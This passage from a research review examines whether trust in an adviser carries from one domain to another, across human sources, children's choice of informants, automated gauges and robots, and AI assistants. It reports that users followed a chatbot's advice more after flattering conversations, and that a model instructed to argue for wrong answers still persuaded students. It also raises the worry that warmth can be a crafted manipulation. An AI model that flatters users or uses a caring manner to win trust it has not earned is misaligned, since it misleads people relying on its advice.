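In the shape experiment, an adviser's skill competed with something irrelevant. People looking for advice more often have to weigh skill against honesty or goodwill, which also matter. The classic experiment on who persuades people, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), does not separate these qualities. Yale students read short articles on four topics, and the experimenters varied the source named at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for instance, named as its source either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of the students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

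The main analysis covered 61 students, each of whom read four articles. A net 23.0% changed their opinion towards an article's position when the source was credible, compared with 6.6% when it was not (those who moved towards the position minus those who moved away). Students learned about the same number of facts from both kinds of source, so the source's name affected whether they accepted an argument but not how well they took it in. Students saw Oppenheimer as more honest than *Pravda*, but he was also far better informed about atomic power, so the experiment can't show which of these persuaded them.

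The results on one of the four topics hint that students took the subject into account when judging a source. The article on the future of cinemas was attributed to either *Fortune* magazine or a syndicated gossip columnist who wrote about films. Only 21% of students considered the columnist trustworthy, yet she moved opinion slightly more than *Fortune* did, by 16.7% compared with 12.9%. Perhaps they thought that she at least knew about the film business. With about 30 readers for each version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

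The effect of the source also weakened over the following month. Hovland and Weiss found that students tended to separate what they had read from where they had read it, and became more willing to accept material they had at first discounted. Similarly, someone who doubts a chatbot's claim about pensions may later remember the claim but forget that it came from a chatbot.

One small experiment did test trustworthiness against relevant expertise. It shows that trustworthiness can matter more, but not that it usually does. Lui and Standing (1989), in *Communicator credibility*, had 36 nuns hear the same message about AIDS from a supposed priest, a supposed doctor or a neutral source. The nuns found the priest significantly more believable than the doctor. This resembles the pension case, in which a trusted confidant gives advice outside his field. But nuns have unusually strong reasons to trust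 priests, and a message about AIDS in the 1980s may have raised moral questions as well as medical ones. The study also measured belief, and the nuns had no decision to make.

### How children choose whom to believe

Young children often choose the right adviser for a task. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) review experiments in which children as young as three met one person good at naming toys and another good at mending them. The children asked the namer what a new toy was called and took broken toys to the mender. If three-year-olds can do this, the ability to trust someone about one thing and not another must be fairly basic.

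Kindness makes it harder for young children to judge advisers domain by domain. In *When do children trust the expert?*, Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013) introduced preschool children to two experts who disagreed, only one of whom had relevant expertise. Five-year-olds believed the relevant expert more often than three-year-olds did. When the researchers then made one expert nice and the other mean, children most readily believed a relevant expert who was nice, but when he was mean they often chose the nice man who knew about something else. Smithsonian Magazine's *Kids Trust Nice People Over Smart People* reports that they believed the nicer man 70% of the time.

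The researchers suggested that children might take niceness as a sign of competence, or might simply prefer the nice man without considering what he knew. Either would be a problem, they wrote in a passage the British Psychological Society quotes, "even if the friendly appearance is a carefully crafted act of manipulation". They were writing about people, but the same worry applies to a company that trains its product to sound caring.

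Croce and Boseovski (2020) review earlier work in *Trait or testimony* and conclude that children follow experts within their field when they know nothing about how kind the experts are. When they know about both kindness and expertise, three- to five-year-olds prefer a nice person without expertise to a mean expert, even on the expert's own subject. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 51 studies of children aged three to six and found medium-to-large preferences both for knowledgeable informants and for those with good social qualities. Children evidently care about both, so a study that varies only one will make it look decisive.

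These experiments mostly compare kindness with meanness, and children may have good reason to avoid mean people. *A matter of trust*, from the University of Louisville, describes an experiment that is closer to companionship because it used characters children already knew and loved. Researchers showed 120 preschoolers unusual fruits and gave them conflicting information from a fruit expert and a cartoon character such as Mickey Mouse. Three-year-olds believed the character, while four- and five-year-olds believed the expert if they were convinced that she knew more.

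Children seem to get better at judging people domain by domain as they grow older. *Epistemic or interpersonal?* reports a study of 134 children in which seven-year-olds chose different informants depending on whether a task called for knowledge or kindness, while five-year-olds still had less trust in what a mean person knew. Adults can still have trouble with this, as participants in the shape experiment did, and they face harder cases than the ones used to test children.

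### When warmth makes someone seem less competent

People can judge someone warmer to be less competent. *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment* (Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues, 2005) reports four studies that generally found this pattern. As Kervyn and colleagues explain, participants read about the behaviour of two people or two groups. When one group was very competent, the other was very incompetent, and the warmth of both was unclear, participants rated the competent group as colder. When the researchers varied warmth and left competence unclear, participants rated the warmer group as less competent.

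In a more recent experiment, reported in *The many faces of compensation*, participants rated the warmer of two groups at 3.56 for competence and the colder at 4.23. Kervyn and colleagues found a related pattern when they gave 79 students information about both warmth and competence. On a scale from −4 to 4, the students rated a highly competent group at 2.89 when it was cold and 1.99 when it was warm, although its behavior was equally competent in both cases.

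We can reconcile these results with the halo effect by looking at what people were comparing. In-Mind's *Social Judgment* says that people assume a warm individual is also competent, but see a trade-off between warmth and competence when they judge social groups. Kervyn and colleagues put more weight on comparison, because the trade-off also appeared when participants judged two individuals side by side. They argue that when people learn one person is cleverer, they expect the other to have some compensating virtue.

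According to *Compensation is for real*, researchers have seen the trade-off between warmth and competence mostly in the laboratory, and it isn't clear how far it extends to real life. *Too old to telework?*, a recent study of hiring, found a strong positive correlation between ratings of warmth and competence, and described this as more consistent with a halo effect.

If a man uses only one assistant, its warmth seems more likely to make him think it competent (a halo) than to make him think it less competent (a trade-off). If he opened a second, curter assistant to check the pension answer, he might begin to think of the first as kind but not very clever. That could protect him from overreliance, but he would still be guessing about the pension advice from the assistant's manner rather than judging each domain separately.

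### When people keep domains apart

To judge advisers domain by domain, people need to know what each one is good at, which isn't easy to work out from experience. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which children met one person who was physically strong and another who named objects correctly. Only children who had correctly identified what each person was like chose the strong one for tasks that needed strength and the accurate one for tasks that needed knowledge.

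Telling people directly who is accurate can help them decide whom to trust. Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015), in *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?*, gave 187 children aged three to five a choice between someone competent but mean and someone incompetent but nice. The Yale Daily News reports that the children could not work out for themselves who was accurate, but learned whom to trust once the researchers told them. The adults in Marks and colleagues' shape experiment also had to work out who was accurate. Politics might have mattered less if the researchers had told them that one source was right 80% of the time and another 50%, but Marks and colleagues did not try this. They also gave no feedback while participants were choosing whom to consult, so a participant who kept choosing a bad source had no way to find out.

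Evidence about accuracy can also change people's minds about advice they have already heard. Schütte and colleagues showed 42 five-year-olds two women who each used the same new word for a different object. The children then saw one of the women name familiar things wrongly, such as calling a baby a car. When the experimenter asked again what the word meant, 69% chose the object that the reliable woman had named. More than half of these children explained their choice by saying how reliable the speakers were. The man could similarly reconsider the pension advice if he found out how often the assistant is wrong about pensions, without thinking less of it as a confidant.

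He has only one adviser and no record of its accuracy on pensions, so he will find it hard to judge domain by domain. If he treats the assistant as he would a person, he will probably think somewhat better of its pension advice than he has reason to, though these studies don't show how much better.

People may not treat an AI companion as they would a person. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots based on how accurate they had been, but generally trusted humans even when the humans had been wrong. The children's beliefs about how far a voice assistant had a mind or will of its own helped explain how much they trusted it. But an AI companion that listens to someone's troubles every evening may seem more like a person to them than a voice assistant does to a child.

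## Do people trust an automated system as a whole or part by part?

People usually do something in between. When one part of an automated system fails, they lose trust in that part and, in most experiments, some trust in parts that still work. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, because someone who supervises a factory or an aircraft has to decide which machines to leave alone. The participants in these experiments relied on a machine, as the man with the pension question does, but they had not confided in it.

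Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a modern car, which may have automatic cruise control, collision warnings and lane-keeping. A driver with component-specific trust judges each automated part by its own record, so if the cruise control braked for no reason, she would trust it less but still trust the lane-keeping as much as before. A driver with system-wide trust treats the parts as one unit, so her experience with one part changes her trust in all of them.

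### The pasteurisation plant

The earliest experiments suggested that people trust a system part by part. In studies published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that the plant had two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could set to automatic or manual control. One of the three occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. Lopez and colleagues report that trust in one component could change without any change in trust in the others.

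Participants' use of the automation depended on more than their trust in it. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) combined their trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases in a statistical model. The model accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. Someone who distrusts a pump's controller may still leave it on if they expect to do worse themselves. Similarly, someone may follow pension advice they doubt because they trust their own ability to work out the answer even less.

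*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two further experiments with a simulated plant. When participants distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component or in other systems.

An assistant that uses one model to answer questions about both marriage and pensions looks more like one component with two functions than two components. If users see it that way, this finding suggests trust will carry over between the two subjects. But Lopez and colleagues argue that people divide up a system according to how it appears to them, which may not match how its software works.

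### One unreliable gauge

Later experiments found that distrust did spread between components. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants did a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft while they watched two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that advised on failures. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate of reliability.

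With only two gauges, one bad aid makes up half the system, so Rice and Geels used four gauges in 2010, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the flying task because it might have left participants too busy to keep track of each aid. Distrust still spread. According to *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid, 2014), it spread even when participants had accurate information about each aid. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports much the same for four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable.

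Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in 2013. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, describe such an experiment, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid either raised false alarms or missed real faults. Both kinds of error made participants depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, also found that people monitoring two drones trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less when the other was unreliable.

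These results conflict with the plant experiments less than the two labels suggest. Lopez and colleagues describe the later finding as a "pull down", in which people lose trust in the faulty part and a smaller amount in the reliable ones. They count any spread as system-wide trust, so someone who loses a great deal of trust in one gauge and very little in the rest is put in the same category as someone who trusts every gauge equally. Asking how far trust spreads is more useful than asking which label applies.

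Similarity between the components may explain some of the difference. The gauge aids all did the same job, so participants could reasonably have suspected that a fault in one would turn up in the others. In Lee and Moray's plant, the heater and the pumps did different jobs, but two of the three machines were pumps, so similarity can't explain all of the difference.

### The oxygen masks

The gauge experiments tested people who were operating equipment. To test whether passengers react the same way, Winter and colleagues asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, an alarm sounds, the oxygen masks drop, and the pilot explains that the automation controlling the masks has failed and there is no emergency. In the other, nothing goes wrong. Participants rated their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat-back video screens from −3 to +3. Those who read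 about the failure gave lower ratings, and in most cases trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 Americans. They asked another 120 to imagine a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full, and to rate other equipment such as the brakes. Mehta and Rice (2016), in *System Wide Trust*, used the masks again and added ratings of five people, including the pilot, the flight attendants and the airline's chief executive. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, described a flight that descends unexpectedly and a pilot who tells the passengers that he made an error and will correct it. Participants trusted the equipment less as well, though they could have responded by trusting the autopilot more.

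The table gives the effect of the failure as partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in ratings that the failure explains, leaving aside variation explained by other factors in the analysis. By a common rule of thumb, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 a large one.

| Experiment | Participants | What went wrong | Effect on all ratings | Effect without the device or person at fault |
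|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | 98 | Oxygen masks | 0.09 | Not reported |
| Rice and colleagues, flight | 94 | Oxygen masks | 0.37 | Not reported |
| Rice and colleagues, car | 120 | Fuel warning light | 0.33 | Not reported |
| Mehta and Rice | 392 | Oxygen masks | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 400 | Pilot's mistake | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The two largest figures probably overstate how far distrust spread, because they include ratings of the device that failed. In both experiments, the loss of trust also varied considerably between devices. The last two rows are better evidence because the effect stayed large when the researchers excluded whatever had gone wrong.

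Participants had some reason to connect the masks with the other equipment, though Winter and colleagues call doing so "to some extent, illogical." The participants knew nothing about how reliable the landing gear was, and the same airline maintains both. If it has neglected the masks, it may have neglected the landing gear too. In the gauge experiments, people could watch the other aids work perfectly, so they had less reason to doubt them.

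Feelings seem to partly explain why the failure lowered trust in the other equipment. Mehta and Rice asked participants how the story made them feel and used mediation analysis, as Marks and colleagues did in the shape experiment. Among Americans, the correlation between the failure and that trust was −0.52. Once the analysis accounted for feelings, the remaining link was −0.13, small enough to be due to chance. Among Indian participants, the link shrank from −0.35 to −0.18. Mehta and colleagues found a similar pattern after the pilot's mistake.

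Both papers conclude that participants based their trust on emotion, which is more than the data can show. The researchers measured feelings and trust in the same questionnaire, so people may have felt bad because they no longer trusted the aircraft. Rice and colleagues add some support for the role of emotion. They tested about a dozen personal characteristics, including age, income and fear of flying. The only one that predicted how much trust people lost in the working devices was how negatively they said they feel when automation fails.

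### Watching a robot succeed or fail

In most of the experiments above, people judged several devices that each had one job. An AI assistant does many jobs, and the closest parallel is an experiment with robots. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested 32 people in two settings. In one, a real robot with an arm picked up household objects or moved around a room. In the other, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and rode in a simulated self-driving car that parked or dealt with traffic.

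Each participant first sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks, then watched it attempt two others. It either succeeded at both or failed at both. They then rated their trust again for the same three tasks, and also for the two they had just watched.

Participants' trust in the robot changed much more for tasks of the same type as those they had watched. In the household setting, their final trust in it for a task of the same type differed from their trust for the watched task by only 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle explained that she trusted it with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes.

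Soh and colleagues also report that watching the robot changed trust in tasks of the other type, though by less. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the size of each change but not its direction. A person who moved one rating up a point and another down a point would show an average change of one point, not zero. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore come from people giving slightly different answers the second time. This doesn't undermine the comparison between similar and dissimilar tasks, since that inconsistency would affect both.

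How far trust carried over also depended on the difficulty of the tasks. People who saw the car succeed at a hard task extended most of that trust to easier ones, where their ratings differed by 1.25 points on average. When they saw it succeed at an easy task, their trust in harder ones differed by 2.43 points. After failures, distrust seemed to carry over more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was not statistically significant.

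### A model of transfer between tasks

Soh and colleagues turned these findings into several mathematical models. The easiest one to interpret treats trust as a separate expectation for every task and updates all of them in four steps after each demonstration.

1. The model places each task at a point in an abstract space, using the words that describe it. Tasks that people treat alike, such as picking up an apple and picking up a lemon, end up close together.
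2. It gives each task a starting score for how well a person expects the robot to do.
3. When the robot succeeds or fails at a task, the model raises or lowers that task's score by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It adjusts the scores of other tasks too, by less the further away they are.
4. It converts each score into a level of trust between 0 and 1.

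In the simplest version, the effect of a first demonstration of task A on the score for task B is

change in B = e^(−d²) × change in A

where d is the distance between the two tasks and e is about 2.718. At a distance of 0.5, B's score changes by 78% as much as A's. At a distance of 1 the figure is 37%, and at a distance of 2 it is only 2%.

The multiplier plays the same role as ρ in the earlier formula for carrying competence from one domain to another. But ρ describes how well an adviser's real accuracy in one domain predicts its accuracy in another, while d describes how similar the tasks seem to people. Trust is well calibrated after a demonstration only if the two roughly match. If a man thinks of marriage and pensions as similar "personal questions" when skill at one is a poor predictor of skill at the other, he will carry over too much trust.

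The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why trust passes more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. Soh and colleagues dealt with this by adding imaginary earlier successes and failures to the model, which lower its predictions for tasks that seem hard.

This version predicted the ratings of people it had not been trained on with an average error of 0.16 in the household setting and 0.18 in the driving setting. A model with a single trust score for the robot did slightly worse, with errors of 0.18 and 0.21. A model in which trust never changed had errors of 0.25 and 0.27. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting trust change, and the rest from letting it differ between tasks. However, the test somewhat favored the single-score model, because two of the three tasks each person rated were of the same type as those they had watched.

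### From faulty machines to a comforting one

The evidence best supports the inference that if the man discovered the assistant had given him wrong pension advice, he would probably trust it somewhat less on other subjects too. The companionship question is whether good experience in one domain increases trust in another, and most of these experiments didn't test that.

Gains in trust may not spread as far as losses. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that failures change people's trust more than successes do. A false alarm can make people doubt seven good gauges, but we can't infer from this how much a run of correct alarms would raise their trust in an eighth. Soh and colleagues included successes and found that trust spread mainly to similar tasks, even though the same robot did all the tasks. This is mild evidence against strong spillover from advice about marriage to advice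 about pensions.

The evidence is only mild because nobody has measured how similar the two subjects seem to someone who discusses both with one assistant. The subjects have little in common as fields of knowledge, but the user types both questions into the same box and gets both answers in the same patient tone, whereas picking up a lemon looks nothing like crossing a room. Lopez and colleagues found that even the number of voices in a simulated smart home affected whether distrust spread between rooms.

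These experiments also gave people a different kind of experience from companionship. Participants could see whether the robot picked up the lemon or dropped it, while six weeks of being consoled by a machine produce few results that clear. None of the experiments varied how kind a machine was or gave anyone time to grow attached to it. The passengers only imagined their flight, and the robot's audience watched two demonstrations.

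The passenger experiments come closest to showing that trust spreads through emotion, because they connect trust with how people felt. If good feelings work as bad ones seem to, an evening of comfort could make the man more receptive to the pension advice. But if the cause were only a good mood, he would be just as receptive to a bank's leaflet. The experiments don't separate the effects of mood from those of trust, because everything participants rated belonged to the same flight or airline.

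## Do users carry beliefs about one AI assistant from task to task?

Users' beliefs about an AI assistant seem to carry over partly from one task to another, though probably less than the headline result suggests. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which people used one assistant for three unrelated tasks. Other studies found that people trust a single system more for some tasks than for others. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two kinds of study measured different things.

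### One assistant, three tasks

For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recruited 240 US adults online to work with a simulated all-purpose assistant. Each participant did ten rounds of each of three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The task order was random, with each task coming first, second and third equally often.

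Before each task, participants rated how likely the AI was to answer correctly, on a scale from 0 to 100. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated the AI's chances again. A bonus of up to £3 for good performance gave them a reason to use the AI only when they expected it to do better than them.

The researchers compared each person's belief at the end of one task with their belief at the start of the next. In the main analysis, a 10-point higher ending belief predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher (a slope of 0.296). In a simpler regression, the difference was 4.3 points. If one person finishes the grammar task thinking the AI is right 40% of the time and another finishes thinking 60%, the second would start travel planning about 6 to 9 points higher.

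### How much of this is spillover?

Someone who thinks well of AI in general will give high ratings in every task, whatever happened in the last one. In the experiment, each extra point on a five-point questionnaire about trust in automation predicted a starting belief 8.4 points higher. The researchers checked that knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking did not explain the carry-over, but they did not run this check for trust in automation, which predicted starting beliefs much better than either.

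Two analyses in the paper's appendix come closer to isolating spillover. One compares each person only with herself, testing whether she started a task with a higher belief after ending the previous task with a higher belief than was usual for her. The slope fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That figure is probably too low, because each person moved between tasks only twice and the two moves overlap. Suppose someone starts her second task with an unusually high belief. She will probably finish it with a fairly high belief too. If she then starts the third task at her normal level, her higher ending belief is paired with the lower of her two starting beliefs, which makes any real carry-over look smaller.

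The other analysis uses the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task instead of people's ending beliefs. The order of the tasks was random, so a person's general attitude to AI could not affect that accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points, so starting beliefs were about 5 points higher after the 90% task than after the 30% task.

Five points is a small effect, but it is the experiment's best evidence that experience in one domain changes what people expect in another. However, the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so something about those tasks other than its performance could have influenced the next rating. For instance, an hour of grammar work might put people in a sceptical mood.

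The effect on reliance would be smaller still. In a model that included both factors, a 10-point higher belief in the AI's accuracy was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, and 10 points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. If the link between belief and reliance is causal, someone who lets the AI answer half the time would do so 52% to 53% of the time if their belief in its accuracy were 5 points higher. Biswas and colleagues did not directly test whether the AI's accuracy in one task changed how often people used it in the next.

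### Was the carry-over a mistake?

Biswas and colleagues treat zero carry-over as the rational benchmark because they consider the tasks unrelated. This holds only if an assistant's accuracy at one task is no evidence of its accuracy at another. In the earlier model of how far competence carries over, they assume that ρ is 0. If ρ were 0.3, someone with good evidence for raising her estimate of the assistant's accuracy by 10 points in one task should raise it by 3 in the next, which is what the main analysis found.

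Nobody told the participants that the three accuracies were unrelated, and they could reasonably have expected a well-made assistant to be better than a poor one at most things. The paper doesn't measure how closely real assistants' accuracies correlate across these tasks. So although people carried beliefs from one task to another, the paper doesn't show that they were wrong to.

In this experiment, the carry-over made people's expectations less accurate because of how the researchers had assigned the accuracies. The assistant was 90% accurate on one task, 60% on another and 30% on the third, so the other two tasks averaged 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Someone who knew the design would have lowered her expectations after the assistant did well on a task. The participants couldn't know the design, just as the man with the pension question can't know whether pensions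 are one of his assistant's strong subjects.

### How slowly people learned

Carry-over does more harm if people also learn slowly once they start the new task. To measure this, the researchers compared participants with Bayes' rule, which needs a starting belief and a measure of how firmly the person holds it. A belief "worth ten observations" carries as much weight as ten rounds of actual experience. After some rounds with the AI,

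new belief = (starting belief × its worth in observations + correct answers seen) ÷ (its worth in observations + rounds seen)

Suppose a woman starts the grammar task believing that the AI is right 80% of the time, and this belief carries the weight of ten observations. She then sees the AI get three of ten answers right. By Bayes' rule, she should now expect it to be right (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 55%, of the time. That is still 25 points above the 30% accuracy she saw, because her earlier belief counts as much as the ten rounds.

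The researchers measured how firmly people held their beliefs by asking them, before each task, what they would think after a single right or wrong answer. The woman in the example would say about 82% and 73%. People with firmer beliefs give estimates that are closer together.

Participants changed their reported beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.52 of the required change, depending on how the researchers treated people whose answers to those two questions made no sense. If the woman updated at exactly half the Bayesian rate, she would finish at 67.5%, overestimating the AI by 37.5 points. With a carry-over of 0.3, the extra 12.5 points from her slow learning would also raise her starting belief in the next task by almost 4 points.

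The half rate only summarizes ten rounds. If it held for any number of rounds, the woman's belief would level off at 55% even after hundreds of mistakes, because she would only ever make half of the full 50-point correction.

### Slow learners, or people who didn't move?

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) later reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that participants left their rating unchanged in 67.3% of rounds. The updating rate was 0.49 of the Bayesian step across all rounds, but 0.95 in the rounds where participants changed their rating.

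In the example, an average of 67.5% could come from a group who all believe 67.5%, or equally from one in which half stayed at 80% and half followed Bayes' rule down to 55%. The reanalysis suggests that the truth is closer to the second case, though people also varied from round to round. For 42 of the 240 participants, a flat line best described their ratings in all three tasks.

People who never changed their rating began about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else (29.5 points, compared with 30.5), so being right from the start doesn't explain why they never changed it. By the end of a task, the others had narrowed the gap to 21.1 points, while theirs had stayed the same. The AI's answers surprised both groups equally on average, although being surprised in a given round made people more likely to change their rating.

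A user's belief may change while their rating stays the same. Someone whose belief drops from 80% to 78% may not bother to move the slider, or may be too tired to after twenty rounds. This also makes the 0.95 figure hard to interpret, because a person who waits for several surprises before changing their rating will then make a large change that looks like quick learning from the latest answer.

The reanalysis did not re-estimate carry-over, but it gives another reason to doubt the original slope of 0.3. Someone who answers 80 throughout the experiment ends each task with a belief of 80 and starts the next one at 80. In the regression this looks like perfect carry-over, even though nothing she saw changed her answers. The estimate based on the AI's actual accuracy is much less vulnerable to this problem, because people who never change their ratings can only pull it towards zero.

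### When people treat the same system differently

Trust in the same AI system can vary a lot between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task, in the order the students did them | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Success |
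|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

The paper concludes that the students trusted the agent task by task and had no single level of trust in it. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since four of the five trust ratings are almost the same. Only the email stands out, and all 20 students said it was risky because the agent had sent the message without showing it to them first. That objection doesn't apply when someone asks for advice about his pension and then decides for himself what to do.

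Pochampally and colleagues suggest that this reconciles their results with the earlier experiment. People may carry over a general sense of an assistant's competence while deciding separately how much freedom to give it in each task. That is plausible, but the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so doubts about competence may have played a part.

The students compared internships straight after the email, and their trust went back up to 3.95, the highest of the five, so their annoyance evidently didn't ruin the agent's reputation. But every student did the tasks in the same order, so we can't tell whether they would have trusted the internship advice even more without the email. They also rated each task after seeing the result, by which time a first expectation may no longer matter much.

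### Does general trust in AI matter once people read the advice?

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) seems at first to show that people judge financial advice on its merits, in which case their general opinion of AI would matter little. In the study, 285 US adults each read four short stories about someone with a money problem, such as credit card debt or too much invested in one company's shares, with advice after each story. The advice was written in the style of an AI, a certified financial planner or an online forum, with the same facts and recommendation in every version. Some participants saw the correct source label, some a wrong one and some none.

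People with more general trust in AI also trusted the advice more. Those one standard deviation higher in general trust scored 0.20 higher on trust in the advice and 0.23 higher on stated willingness to follow it. These links shrank substantially when the analysis controlled for how people judged the advice, including how clear and risky it seemed and how knowledgeable its source seemed. The strongest predictor of trust was a rating of the advice's overall quality.

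General trust may still have mattered by changing those judgements. People with more general trust in AI also thought the source of the advice knew more (by 0.17 standard deviations). If general trust makes the source seem more knowledgeable, and this makes people trust its advice more, then comparing only people who found the source equally knowledgeable will hide part of the effect of general trust.

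The study is also weak evidence about AI advice specifically. Many participants saw advice labeled as coming from a planner or a forum, so the link may partly reflect people who rate everything generously. Participants rated clarity, quality and trust one after another on the same page, which tends to make such ratings agree. All the advice was about money, so the study can't show whether the same people would have trusted an AI more or less on another subject.

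### Health, relationships and careers

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) found only modest differences between topics in how often people acted on the advice. The trial recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and then discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, they said whether they had followed its advice.

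Of the people who had discussed health, 73.0% said they had followed the advice, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. People didn't follow advice less often when more depended on it. More than 60% said they had followed it even when an AI program rated the recommended action as highly consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse.

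Similar rates could mean that people trusted the chatbot about equally on all three subjects. They could also hide differences in trust, because whether people follow advice also depends on how easy it is to follow. Someone can start walking after dinner the same day, while changing jobs usually takes longer than three weeks. Participants also chose their own subject, and those who chose careers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Since each person discussed only one subject, the trial can't show whether good advice about a relationship made anyone more willing to follow advice about a job.

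The researchers had an AI program score the chatbot's sycophancy in each conversation. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice, but when the researchers later examined its components, they found that people had followed the advice more often after conversations with more flattery. This result bears on companionship, but the researchers had not planned the comparison and did not control how much the chatbot flattered anyone, so it is more a reason to run an experiment than a finding.

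### What happens when nobody finds out who was right?

In the three-task experiment, participants learned the right answer after every round. Users of real assistants often don't, and this makes a large difference. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments, the first three with psychology students in the US. The students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, half of them about physics. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

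The table gives the share of students who changed to the AI's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: students saw the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| 2: students did not see them | 90% | 89% |
| 3: students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| 3: students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one that students had been unsure about, and about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, it was one they had answered correctly with great confidence, so the AI's advice was always wrong. Experiment 3 gives the clearest comparison because students were randomly chosen to see the correct answers. Those who saw them became much less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong. For the other students, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and the gap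 between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

Trust was also high from the beginning. Most students followed the assistant in the first conversation and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected them to be wary until the assistant had proved itself. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for other participants playing the same role.

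Students had some idea that the inaccurate assistant was worse, even without seeing the answers. In the second experiment, they rated how often it had been incorrect at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the accurate one, but they followed both equally often. If Jones and colleagues had used only a questionnaire, they might have concluded that people can tell good assistants from bad ones without help.

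The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make things up, so its success rates may be higher than those of an ordinary assistant making honest mistakes. Students could also discuss physics in one conversation and probability in the next, so the experiment did not keep subjects separate.

The result still limits how far the three-task experiment applies to the man with the pension question, because he rarely finds out whether the assistant was right about his marriage. If six weeks of conversation have raised his trust, the cause is probably something other than a record of correct answers. He may also have trusted the assistant on pensions from the start, as the students did.

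### Can both sides be right?

People could expect different things from an assistant in different domains and still change all of those expectations after using it in one. In the simplest case,

belief in a domain = usual expectation for that domain + c × change in belief in another domain

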